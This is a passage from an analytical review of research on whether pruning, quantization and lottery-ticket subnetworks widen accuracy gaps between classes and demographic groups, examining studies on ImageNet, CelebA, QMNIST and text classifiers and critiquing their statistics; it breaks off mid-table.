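Images that networks find ambiguous can produce such a floor. If each network has a 60% chance of answering "paddle" and a 40% chance of answering "canoe", the most common answer will differ between two sets of 30 identically trained networks about a quarter of the time. Such images are common. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that two dense ResNet-50 networks disagree on about 15% of ImageNet's test images, although accuracy varied between runs by only about 0.1 percentage points.

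The dense networks' accuracy on PIEs fits this explanation, at 26% on the PIEs found at 30% sparsity and 40% on those found at 90%. Light pruning mostly picks out images that networks were already getting wrong, and heavier pruning adds images that the dense networks more often got right. So roughly 3,000 of the 5,136 PIEs at 90% sparsity are probably due to pruning. This figure is approximate because the same image could be a PIE for both reasons.

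Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, offers evidence of class-level damage that does not depend on retraining. Zhang removed 70% of the weights from an ImageNet transformer in one shot, without fine-tuning. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights from a small part of the dense network that was enough to reproduce its decisions about that class. This reversed most of the total damage to the classes' predicted probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed far less. At least in this network, the damage to a class depends on which weights pruning removes.

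### Is quantization gentler?

Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly than pruning does. They compare fixed-point quantization, with 119 flagged classes, to pruning at 90% sparsity, with 637. But the pruned networks were also almost four points less accurate than the quantized ones.

Quantization loses its advantage over pruning when the two are compared at equal accuracy. Fixed-point quantization and 30% sparsity both gave 76.46% accuracy, but 119 classes were flagged under quantization and 68 under pruning. Quantization does better at equal size. Eight-bit weights take up a quarter of the original memory, about as much as a network at 75% sparsity if one ignores the memory needed to record which weights remain. At 70% sparsity, the nearest level tested, 372 classes were flagged, compared with 119 and 144 for the two 8-bit methods. An engineer with limited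 memory therefore has a good reason to prefer quantization, at least for this network, but the results don't show that it spreads a given loss of accuracy more evenly.

### What the changed images have in common

Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 ImageNet images to 85 volunteers to find out what makes an image a PIE. About half of the images were PIEs, and the volunteers did not know which.

| Property | Other images | PIEs |
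|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Several objects in the image | 39.5% | 59.2% |
| Label hard to tell from similar classes | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 14.4% | 13.7% |

Wrong labels, multiple objects and similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, were much more common among PIEs than among other images. These properties make the answer ambiguous or the label unreliable, but they don't make an image rare. Abstract depictions, which are closest to the atypical examples in the memorization theory, were only slightly more common among PIEs.

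This weakens the popular reading that pruning particularly harms accuracy on minority groups. If an image shows a paddle and a canoe but the label names only one of them, a pruned network that names the other is no worse for a user. A pruned network is also no worse if it stops reproducing a wrong label. Hooker and colleagues themselves ask whether networks are using extra weights to solve a problem that better data cleaning could solve. Confusing similar classes is a real loss, but similar classes need not be rare. Most ImageNet classes also have similar numbers of training images, so the 637 flagged classes provide little evidence about the effect of class size.

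Text classifiers show a similar pattern. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (*As easy as PIE*, 2025) trained 30 networks per setting on four text datasets, using eight pruning methods, including iterative magnitude pruning with a reset to the initial weights. In the two datasets with many categories, they examined the method with the best overall scores and found PIEs in both rare and common categories. The number of PIEs was roughly proportional to category size, except in the most frequent categories. The PIEs tended to be longer texts with more difficult words.

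Their counts also suggest a minimum level of disagreement between dense and pruned models. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all eight pruning methods produced between 4% and 6% PIEs at 20% sparsity in a BiLSTM, an older type of language network. Random pruning produced no more PIEs than the other methods. With iterative magnitude pruning, the figure stayed at 5% up to 70% sparsity, then rose to 14% at 90%.

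The evidence that pruning harms unusual inputs is better for artificially damaged images. Hooker and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on images with added blur, fog and noise. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, accuracy fell from 42.2% in the dense networks to 37.9% at 70% sparsity and 25.3% at 90%. With altered brightness, it fell much less, from 69.5% to 64.1% at 90% sparsity. The 17-point drop with impulse noise is far too large to come from retraining. But the networks had never trained on such images, so this result concerns outliers, and pruning might affect a rare group in the training data differently.

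### Error rates by age and gender

CelebA allows a more direct test of the claim about minorities because it labels each face as male or not and young or not. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, while blond women make up 14%. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 networks every 500 steps between steps 1,000 and 9,000 of a 10,000-step training run, which left the last 1,000 steps for the networks to recover. The table shows averages over ten dense networks and ten networks at 95% sparsity. A false positive is a person wrongly classified as blond, and a false negative is a blond person wrongly classified as not blond.

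| Group | Error, dense → pruned | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Young | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Older | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |
| Young men | 2.28% → 2.47% | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% |
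| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

Before pruning, older people had higher rates than young people on all three measures, and pruning widened every gap, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Among older men who were not blond, the false positive rate doubled from about 11 to about 22 per 1,000.

The results for gender depend on whether increases in error are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Hooker and colleagues stress that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% relative to its starting value for men and only 6.3% for women, and conclude that compression amplifies existing bias. In percentage points, the rate rose by 0.46 for men and 0.27 for women. Women had the higher rate to begin with, so the gap shrank slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0 points. The false negative rate rose by 5.3 points for men and 7.7 points for women, but men started with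 the higher rate, so that gap also shrank, from 43.6 to 41.1 points.

A third calculation again supports the original conclusion. The dense networks recognised only 37% of blond men, compared with 81% of blond women, so men had fewer correct answers to lose. Pruning reduced the number of correct answers by 14% for men and 9.5% for women. Whether pruning hurt men or women more therefore depends on how harm is defined, but by any definition most of the disadvantage of blond men was already present in the dense networks.

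The table also has no standard deviations, and the rarest group, blond men, is small. CelebA's test set has about 20,000 images. If blond men are as rare there as in the training data, it includes about 170 of them, and the rise of 5.3 points means that the average network misses about nine more.

Hooker and colleagues found that rare attributes are overrepresented among the CelebA images with the largest taxicab distances. This fits the idea that pruning harms minorities, but answers for underrepresented groups may also vary more between dense networks, which could produce some of the same pattern. The count of CelebA PIEs is harder to accept. According to the 2019 study, 16.17% of the test images are PIEs at 90% sparsity, and accuracy on them is 50.4%. Mistakes on PIEs alone would then make up 8% of the test set, but the reported error rate for the whole test set is 5.9%. At least one of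 these figures must be wrong. (The corresponding ImageNet figures are consistent with each other.)

Later CelebA experiments by Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, came out differently for moderate pruning.

### How much groups vary without pruning

The CelebA results would be easier to judge if the study had reported how much each group's error rate varies between dense networks. Zhuang and colleagues measured this in ten dense networks with the same task and architecture. The standard deviation of accuracy was up to 3.3 times as large for older people as for the whole test set, and the standard deviation of the false negative rate was up to 4.6 times as large for men. Accuracy on single classes also varied more than average accuracy, by up to 4 times on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100.

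Some of this extra variation arises simply because groups have fewer test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found that whether a network gets one image wrong tells almost nothing about whether it gets another wrong. Errors then behave like independent coin flips, each with its own bias. If εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, the standard deviation of accuracy on n images is

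√(Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)) / n.

For the full test set of 10,000 images, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. For a group of 50 images with typical error rates, it gives about 2.1 points. The difference in accuracy between one dense and one pruned network would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so retraining alone would produce a gap of six points or more in roughly one comparison out of twenty. A group with a higher error rate would usually vary more.

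Jordan found that networks that did well on half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. This implies that their high scores came from chance rather than better quality, so much of the variation in accuracy on a small group would disappear with a larger test set. However, when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, Jordan found real differences in quality between runs.

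Predictions for minority groups may also be less stable during training. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tracked how small networks' predictions changed from one epoch to the next after accuracy had settled. When the networks predicted income, the smallest group was women with high incomes, and the share of predictions that changed at least once was almost twice as high for them as for any other group.

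Ganesh and colleagues traced the variation mainly to the order of the training data. They gave 50 networks different initial weights but the same data order, and the gaps between groups rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.92 on CelebA. With the same initial weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.01. The most recent batches had the largest effect, and one more epoch in a chosen order could shift accuracy from one group to another with little effect on the average. The networks had one hidden layer, and for CelebA their inputs were features from a larger pretrained network, so the result may not apply to a ResNet trained from scratch. If it does, a pruned network's accuracy on a minority group could depend noticeably on which examples came last in retraining.

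Fixing the random seed, which determines the initial weights and data order, does not remove the variation between training runs. Qian, Pham and colleagues, in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained 16 networks with the same seed, data and settings. The remaining differences came from the software, for example rounding errors that depend on the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. With one bias-reduction method on CelebA, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions still ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

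Such variation can reverse a conclusion. On another dataset, Qian and colleagues found a pair of runs in which a debiasing method lowered a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1%, but over 16 runs the method raised the average from 7.4% to 8.7%. Only 34.4% of the 32 fairness papers they surveyed used more than one training run.

The problem also affects UTKFace, the dataset that Tran and colleagues used to test their theory of pruning. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that changing the random seed altered accuracy on Asian faces more than any training choice it tested did.

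No standard number of runs makes a comparison reliable. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated that speech models need from 1 to 94 runs per configuration, depending on the groups, the measure and the size of difference to detect. These estimates are rough because they rest on only six runs. Ganesh and colleagues suggest a check that takes less compute, measuring the gaps between groups after each of the later epochs of a single run. In their experiments, the gaps varied about as much between epochs as between separately trained networks.

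## Winning tickets tested across classes and demographic groups

Hooker and colleagues did not test winning tickets, which might keep more accuracy on rare cases because they are retrained from the start. Only a few studies have broken down the accuracy of subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) by class or demographic group. The two largest studies pruned networks to sparsities of about 99% and above, whether or not the subnetworks still matched the dense network's accuracy, so many of the subnetworks they tested are probably not winning tickets.

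### A regression on 120,906 pruned networks

Paganini trained four kinds of image classifier, from the small LeNet to ResNet-18, on eight datasets of digits, letters, clothes and photographs. Each network went through 20 rounds of training and pruning. In some runs the surviving weights were reset to their initial values after each round, and in others they kept their trained values. Paganini combined each treatment with seven pruning methods, some of which remove whole channels or choose weights at random. Only two of the fourteen combinations, layer-wise and global magnitude pruning of single weights with a reset, are IMP in the usual sense.

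Paganini then fitted a linear equation to the accuracy of each class in each pruned network. Apart from some products of these terms, it is

accuracy after pruning = A × eˢ + B × s + C × a₀ + D × q + E × r + F × H + settings.

Here s is the sparsity, a₀ is the class's accuracy before pruning, and q is the quartile of a₀. r is the class's share of the training data minus the share it would have if all classes were the same size. H is the average entropy of the class's images, which measures in bits how varied their pixel values are. "Settings" stands for constants that depend on the dataset, the architecture, the pruning method and the treatment of the weights. The equation accounts for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy (adjusted R² = 0.753).

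The coefficient E is 1.24. In a dataset with ten classes, a class with 5% of the data would therefore score about 6.2 points lower after pruning than a class with 10% of the data and the same accuracy beforehand. The coefficient F is −0.024, so each additional bit of entropy is associated with a loss of 2.4 points. Paganini uses entropy to represent visual complexity, but the measure is crude because it ignores where the pixels are. Scrambling an image's pixels would leave its entropy unchanged.

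Paganini concludes that accuracy falls more on underrepresented and complex classes as sparsity increases. The regression does not test whether this difference grows with sparsity, because it has no interaction term between class share and sparsity. It therefore estimates the same 6.2-point shortfall at 20% sparsity as at 98%. If pruning caused the shortfall, one would expect it to be close to zero after light pruning and to grow as more weights are removed.

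The fit allows the effect of a class's initial accuracy to change with sparsity, and the estimated effect weakens as sparsity rises. If one class starts ten points ahead of another in the same quartile, its expected lead is 2.4 points smaller at 90% sparsity than at 20%. This may only reflect networks that are close to guessing, where all differences shrink, but it does not support the idea that pruning generally widens existing gaps.

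The regression also has no interaction term between class share and weight treatment, so it cannot show whether rare classes do better or worse when the weights are reset to their initial values. This comparison matters most for winning tickets.

### The same classes, measured many times

The regression has 949,298 observations, and both coefficients are statistically significant by a wide margin. But these observations are repeated measurements of only 212 different classes. (The fit must also leave out some networks. Every dataset has at least ten classes, yet there are fewer than eight observations per network, and QMNIST is missing from the table of coefficients.)

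Most of the 212 classes provide no information about the effect of class size. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, have equal numbers of images in every class, and MNIST is nearly balanced. The estimate of E therefore depends almost entirely on the 72 classes in SVHN and EMNIST. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, in which the digit 1 is far more common than 9. EMNIST has 62 classes of handwritten digits, capital letters and lowercase letters.

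Rarity and difficulty are also hard to separate in EMNIST. Some classes look almost the same, such as the digit 0 and the letter O, and pixel entropy doesn't measure that resemblance. If the rarer classes are also the ones that resemble common classes, the regression will attribute some of the resulting errors to class size. The effect of class size within EMNIST is also small. An average-sized class makes up 1.6% of the data, so even a class with almost no training images would score only about two points lower.

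The repeated measurements also make the standard errors too small, because the observations are correlated. Successive rounds of one network share most of their weights, a network assigns each image to only one class, and a hard class tends to be hard for every network. Paganini's table gives a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.914, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the errors of neighbouring observations. A value of 2 would mean no correlation. The standard errors allow for correlation between observations up to three rows apart, but a single network can contribute 200 rows or more.

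E would lose its statistical significance if its standard error were about 27 times larger. If all observations of a class carried the same information, the true standard error could be up to √(949,298 / 212), or about 67, times as large as one that treats them as independent. The actual factor lies somewhere between 1 and 67, so the sample is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. An analysis that grouped the errors by class would have shown whether E is still significant, and the positive sign of E may well survive it.

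### One writer's digits

Paganini's second experiment compares groups of people instead of classes, using QMNIST, which adds information about the writers to MNIST's handwritten digits. Two of the groups in its test set are employees of the US standards agency NIST, and the third is high school students, whose digits are known to be harder to read. Paganini ran 20 rounds of global pruning with a reset on a LeNet, which left about 800 weights (98.6% sparsity). Average accuracy over six repetitions fell from about 97% to about 78%, so these networks are not winning tickets.

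The three groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. But in the one network for which Paganini plots individual writers, accuracy on writer 469's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. Each writer contributed between 34 and 134 test digits. Even with 34 digits, random variation around the 78% average would have a standard deviation of only about seven points, so a result 30 points below average is unlikely to be due to which digits this person wrote. It could still be due to chance in training, and a different network might fail on a different writer. Paganini does not report whether the other five networks also failed on writer 469.

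Tilted handwriting explains some of the differences between writers. For each group, Paganini fitted a straight line relating accuracy to how far a writer's digits lean from the vertical. The table shows the accuracy these lines predict for upright digits and for digits with a slope of 0.2, a lean of about 11 degrees.

| Writers | Upright, dense → pruned | Leaning, dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| NIST employees, series 0 | 98.8% → 85.4% | 98.3% → 79.5% |
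| NIST employees, series 1 | 98.3% → 83.1% | 98.1% → 78.4% |
| High school students | 97.4% → 77.1% | 95.7% → 71.2% |

A digit's tilt hardly affected the dense network's accuracy, but it lowered the pruned network's accuracy by five or six points. Paganini explains the drop by saying that the smaller network can no longer compensate for the digit's angle.

The lines also suggest that, at the same tilt, the students lost about five to seven points more than the employees, a difference Paganini does not discuss. The group averages look alike partly because the students tend to write more upright digits, which offsets their larger loss. The fits have no standard errors, so this is only an indication.

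Class size is a less convincing explanation here. The digit 5 is the rarest class in the training data and lost a lot of accuracy, while the digit 1 is the most common and kept its lead in accuracy. Paganini suggests that the imbalance, though minimal, may contribute. But a 1 is also easier to draw and recognise than a 5.

Paganini proposes that engineers take the pruned networks that meet a minimum accuracy and compare them on sparsity and on the accuracy gap between their best and worst classes. An engineer can discard any network if another is both sparser and has a smaller gap. Among AlexNet classifiers with at least 98% accuracy on MNIST, the remaining candidates came from different pruning methods, so no single method was best. An engineer who valued a small gap a hundred times as much as sparsity would have chosen a network at about 68% sparsity.

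### Reviews and comments

The most direct test of IMP on demographic groups uses text classifiers. In *Is the Lottery Fair?*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) pruned a feed-forward network that sums word representations and an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence. In each of 20 rounds, they removed 35% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their initial values. They repeated every experiment five times.

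Three of the datasets are Danish, German and British Trustpilot customer reviews, which the networks classified as positive or negative. Hansen and Søgaard grouped the reviews by the reviewer's gender, age (35 and under, or over 35) and region. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, grouped by the race and gender of the people they mention. A disparity on CivilComments is therefore between comments about different groups, rather than between writers from different groups as on Trustpilot.

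To measure disparity, Hansen and Søgaard used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls both when a classifier misses examples of a class and when it assigns too many examples to it. At each level of sparsity they calculated

D = largest |F1(run i, group m) − F1(run j, group n)|, with m ≠ n and i ≠ j.

D is the biggest difference in F1 between any two groups in any two runs. "Fairness sensitivity to pruning" is the slope of a straight line fitted to D over the pruning rounds, multiplied by 100. A sensitivity of 0.5 means D grows by half a point of F1 per round, or about 9.5 points over 19 rounds.

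The table shows the sensitivity with ordinary training, followed by the sensitivity with a robust training method.

| Network and pruning | Danish reviews | German reviews | British reviews | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layer-wise | −0.18 → −0.04 | 0.28 → 0.32 | −0.23 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.09 |
| Feed-forward, global | 0.23 → 0.35 | 1.38 → 0.88 | 1.05 → −0.04 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
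| LSTM, layer-wise | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.41 → −0.28 | 0.21 → −0.08 | 0.82 → 1.34 |
| LSTM, global | 1.10 → 0.26 | 0.20 → −0.61 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 0.01 |

With ordinary training, the sensitivity is positive in 14 of 16 settings and averages 0.43. The average is much higher with global pruning than with layer-wise pruning in the feed-forward networks (0.75 versus 0.09), but only slightly higher in the LSTMs. Hansen and Søgaard describe the overall increase in disparity as small and most pronounced at high pruning rates.

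Half of the 20 sparsity levels in most of the plots are above 98.6%, and the last networks keep only 0.03% of their weights. These high levels strongly influence a slope fitted over the whole range, so the slope is of little use to an engineer who wants to prune a text classifier by 80% or 90%.

### What the sensitivity measure picks up

D can grow even if pruning treats every group alike. Suppose two groups both score 0.80 in four runs and 0.60 in a fifth. D is then 0.20, even though the groups score equally in every run. Heavy pruning makes training less stable, so bad runs like the fifth become more common as sparsity increases. Hansen and Søgaard acknowledge that the disparities seem to result partly from this instability.

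The formula also requires the two runs to differ, so D never compares two groups within the same network. That is the comparison that matters to users, because they all use the same deployed network.

Small test sets also widen the measured gap between groups. The German reviews have 42 groups with only 100 test items each, so noise alone will put the best and worst scores far apart, even if the classifier is equally good for every group. The last two columns below estimate this gap for a single network, assuming that all groups have the same true accuracy, errors are independent, and F1 varies about as much as accuracy.

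| Dataset | Groups | Test items per group | Expected gap at 85% accuracy | Expected gap at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish reviews | 20 | 500 | 6 points | 8 points |
| German reviews | 42 | 100 | 16 points | 20 points |
| British reviews | 50 | 200 | 11 points | 15 points |
| CivilComments | 7 | 100 | 10 points | 12 points |

The gap grows as accuracy falls because scores near 70% vary more than scores near 85%. If pruning lowered accuracy from 85% to 70% for every German group, the expected gap would rise by about four points. Over 19 cuts, that rise would give a sensitivity of more than 0.2, even though pruning affected every group equally. Differences between runs would raise the sensitivity further.

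The measure tends to rise whenever networks become less accurate or less stable, so 14 positive values out of 16 are not good evidence that the groups' scores moved apart, even though that count would be very unlikely if the measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The larger values, such as 1.38 and 1.10, are harder to explain by small test sets alone, but a few failed runs could produce them. Averaging each group's score over the five runs before comparing groups would remove most of the instability. Calculating the gap within each network and then averaging the gaps would also keep a bad run from counting as a disparity.

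### Robust training

Hansen and Søgaard repeated the experiments with distributionally robust optimization, a training method that minimises the loss under an unfavourable reweighting of the training data, in effect giving more weight to examples with high loss. The version they used does not require group labels.

Robust training lowered the sensitivity in 8 of 16 settings, three with feed-forward networks and five with LSTMs. The average sensitivity fell from 0.43 to 0.22, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18).

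Even the eight improvements are not all comparable. Some heavily pruned networks gave the same answer to every text, and Hansen and Søgaard left these out when they fitted the slopes. In four of the eight settings, the curve for robust training stops earlier than the one for ordinary training. For the Danish LSTM with global pruning, for example, ordinary training gives a slope of 1.10 over 20 levels of sparsity, while robust training gives 0.26 over only 12 levels, ending at 99.1%. Since disparity grew mostly at the highest sparsities, leaving those levels out would lower the slope even if robust training did not reduce disparity.

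Hansen and Søgaard changed the training but kept the rule for choosing weights. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) instead extracts less biased subnetworks from ordinary trained networks by searching directly for equal treatment.

### A small medical test

Muckatira (2020) had already looked at sex and age in *Properties Of Winning Tickets On Skin Lesion Classification*, pruning a ResNet-18 that sorts images of skin lesions into eight categories. The network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and nine rounds of pruning each removed another 2%, for a final sparsity of only 18%.

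Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.1% for men and from 56.1% to 66.0% for women, which widened the gap from about two points to four. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients shrank from 25 points to 16. Muckatira concludes that pruning affects subgroups differently.

Most of the gains probably came from training more layers rather than from pruning. Muckatira trained only the last part of the unpruned network but all layers of the pruned ones. The largest jump came at the first cut, when accuracy on patients over 60 rose from 41.7% to 53.4% even though only 2% of the weights were removed. After that, their accuracy moved between 51% and 56% with no clear trend. The gap between the sexes was 3.9 points at 14% sparsity, 1.7 at 16% and 3.9 again at 18%. Such fluctuations are expected from retraining, but the study reports no repeated runs that could confirm this explanation.

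Researchers were slow to follow up. For a direct test of fairness, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still cited Hansen and Søgaard's.

### The worst class in recent tests

Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, asks whether a company could replace a dense classifier with a ticket of the same accuracy without changing anything else. One measure is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. The table shows the average difference between tickets and dense networks on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

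| Network | Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | −0.16 | +0.12 | −1.57 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 80% | −1.17 | −1.30 | −3.54 |

The worst class did about as well as the average in all three cases. The tickets did lose accuracy on images with added noise or altered brightness and contrast, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' results for gradually pruned networks. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so the worst-class comparison tests difficult classes rather than rare ones. The worst class may also differ between the ticket and the dense network.

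It is debatable whether these subnetworks count as tickets. Kim chose the masks in a single pruning step, reset the weights to their initial values and trained at a learning rate of 0.1, a combination that had failed in earlier experiments on similar networks. At 80% sparsity, the same mask was about as accurate with new random weights (94.3%) as with the original initial weights (94.4%). The subnetworks match the dense network's accuracy, but they would not pass Ma and colleagues' stricter test, which requires the original weights to outperform new ones.

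Kim also examined a common setup in which the system accepts a classifier's confident answers automatically and sends the rest to a person for review. Kim set the confidence threshold so that the dense network sent about 10% of images to review, then used the same threshold for the ticket. In settings where accuracy was close, between 7% and 10% of the decisions changed. A decision can change even when the answer stays the same, because confidence can drop from just above the threshold to just below it. Kim proves that even two networks with identical answers can differ on any share of these decisions.

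Much of this change probably comes from retraining and not from the missing weights. In one comparison at 80% sparsity, tickets changed 8.5% of decisions, a short version of IMP changed 9.0%, and random masks with the same number of weights per layer changed 8.6%. In another comparison, networks that kept their trained weights and were gently fine-tuned changed only 3.7%, against 8.5% for tickets. A company that wants a pruned network to behave like the old one has a reason to avoid resetting the weights. Kim did not break these decisions down by class, so it is unknown whether some kinds of image moved to review more often.

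### What tickets keep besides accuracy

In *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared sparse and dense networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, measuring performance on data unlike the training data, how well the networks' confidence reflected their accuracy, how easy their decisions were to interpret, and how flat the loss was around the trained weights. At a suitable sparsity, winning tickets equalled or beat the dense network on all four measures.

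The suitable sparsity ranged from 20% to 99.08%. When each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, these figures correspond to 1 and 21 rounds. The finding is therefore compatible with a ticket that passes every test after one round and fails soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues report that confidence and performance on some kinds of unfamiliar data were the most sensitive to pruning.

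*Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?* evaluates four aspects of tickets, none of which is accuracy by group. According to a review of the study, tickets did well on ordinary test accuracy but were more easily affected by corrupted images. Randomly pruned networks and networks pruned before training were less accurate than tickets but had more reliable confidence scores. Large networks could lose more of their weights than small ones before they fell behind, and CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, was harder than CIFAR-10.

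Some of the predictions that differ between a ticket and the full network may be improvements. In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) studied IMP with some wrong training labels and found that the best pruned networks estimated the true probability of each label much better than the full networks did.

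## Experiments where moderate pruning does not widen gaps

In the experiments on image classifiers and winning tickets, the clearest damage appeared at high sparsity. Engineers often stop pruning earlier, while average accuracy is still close to the dense network's. Two studies examined this range closely and found that pruning does not always cause unequal loss right away. In one of them, light pruning slightly narrowed the gaps between classes. Both used different measures from the earlier studies, which partly explains the disagreement.

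### Class gaps when every class is the same size

Tran and colleagues found that pruning on face data tended to raise accuracy in classes where it was already high and lower it in the others, but their classes also differed greatly in size. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, tested for the same effect on datasets with classes of equal size. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, pruned each network to a half, a quarter, a tenth, a twentieth and a fiftieth of its weights, and fine-tuned the remaining weights. Most of their comparisons used CIFAR-10 and residual networks with 20 to 110 layers.

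A class's recall is the share of its images that the network gets right. Good and colleagues compare it with the network's overall accuracy and define the normalized recall balance as

b = (recall − accuracy) / accuracy.

In their example, a two-class network has 80% accuracy, with recalls of 90% and 70%. After pruning, accuracy is 60% and the recalls are 70% and 50%. Each class's recall is 10 points from the average both before and after pruning. But 10 points is an eighth of 80 and a sixth of 60, so the normalized balances grow from ±1/8 to ±1/6, a factor of 4/3.

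With more than two classes, this factor differs from class to class. Good and colleagues therefore plot each class's balance after pruning (b′) against its balance before (b) and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is

α = Σ b × b′ / Σ b²,

where the sums run over all classes. In the example, α is 4/3. A slope above 1 means that the classes have moved further from the average, which the paper calls intensification, and a slope below 1 means that they have moved closer to it.

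A plain average of the factors would be much less stable than the slope, which gives almost no weight to classes whose balance is near zero before pruning. In one network with 90.26% accuracy, a class with 90.3% recall fell slightly behind after pruning. Its factor was about −64 because its balance before pruning was almost zero. One more mistake on that class before pruning would have made the factor positive.

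### Light and heavy pruning

With magnitude pruning, the slopes were mostly below 1 at low sparsity and above 1 at high sparsity, with an uncertain range in between. In the 32-layer network at 95% sparsity, for example, the slope averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.3 to 1.7 across the 30 networks, so the widening was consistent across training runs.

Good and colleagues also report how much recall varies between classes. The table shows their variances for magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, converted to standard deviations in percentage points.

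| Network | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 11.6 |

The accuracy gap between classes narrows by at most 0.4 points at 50% sparsity but widens by 5 to 12 points at 98%. By 90% sparsity, the gap in every network is already larger than in its dense version.

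The gaps widen more in smaller networks. The paper's abstract says this too, but its conclusion says that greater model complexity makes the effect stronger. The statistical tests support the abstract. At 95% and 98% sparsity, each network had a significantly higher slope than the next larger one, except that the two largest did not differ. One would expect this if the remaining capacity matters, because a smaller network has fewer weights left at the same sparsity.

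Harder datasets tended to have higher slopes too. Comparisons of CIFAR-10 with the simpler MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are hard to interpret because the experiments on those two datasets used a different architecture, LeNet-5. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used the same 56-layer network, and CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, had a significantly higher slope only at 95% and 98% sparsity.

The choice of weights to remove made a smaller difference. Gradient pruning estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, distorts this estimate because removing any weight reduces the penalty. Good and colleagues' undecayed pruning subtracts the penalty before ranking the weights. At 98% sparsity in ResNet-56, the standard deviation between classes was 10.2 points with undecayed pruning and 11.9 with magnitude pruning. Undecayed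 pruning was also usually slightly more accurate, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect a better network overall.

### What the slope measures

In the two-class example, α is above 1 even though the gap between the classes is 20 points both before and after pruning. Dividing by accuracy makes α rise whenever accuracy falls and the gap in points stays the same. But the ratio of the classes' error rates falls from 3 (30% against 10%) to 1.7 (50% against 30%).

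Good and colleagues reply that randomly pruned networks also lost accuracy, but had slopes below 1 at every sparsity. This reply is weak because the slope depends on whether the same classes stay ahead. With random pruning, the slopes were negative, so classes that had been ahead tended to fall behind. The reported standard deviation between classes rose from 6 points to 39 at 50% sparsity. A slope below 1 can therefore occur when the classes become more equal, or when they become far less equal and change order.

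A useful comparison is a network in which pruning multiplies every class's error rate by the same factor k. Each class's distance from the average then also grows by k, so

α = k × (accuracy before / accuracy after).

If k is 2, every gap in percentage points doubles, even though each class's errors grow by the same proportion. A slope above this value would show that weak classes also lost more relative to their earlier errors.

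### Slopes for lottery tickets

In an appendix, Good and colleagues applied the lottery ticket procedure to 10 ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10. They also tested CHIP, a method that removes whole channels, on 15 networks. The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy figures using the formula above.

| Method | Weights left | Accuracy, dense → pruned | Slope α | α if all errors changed by the same factor |
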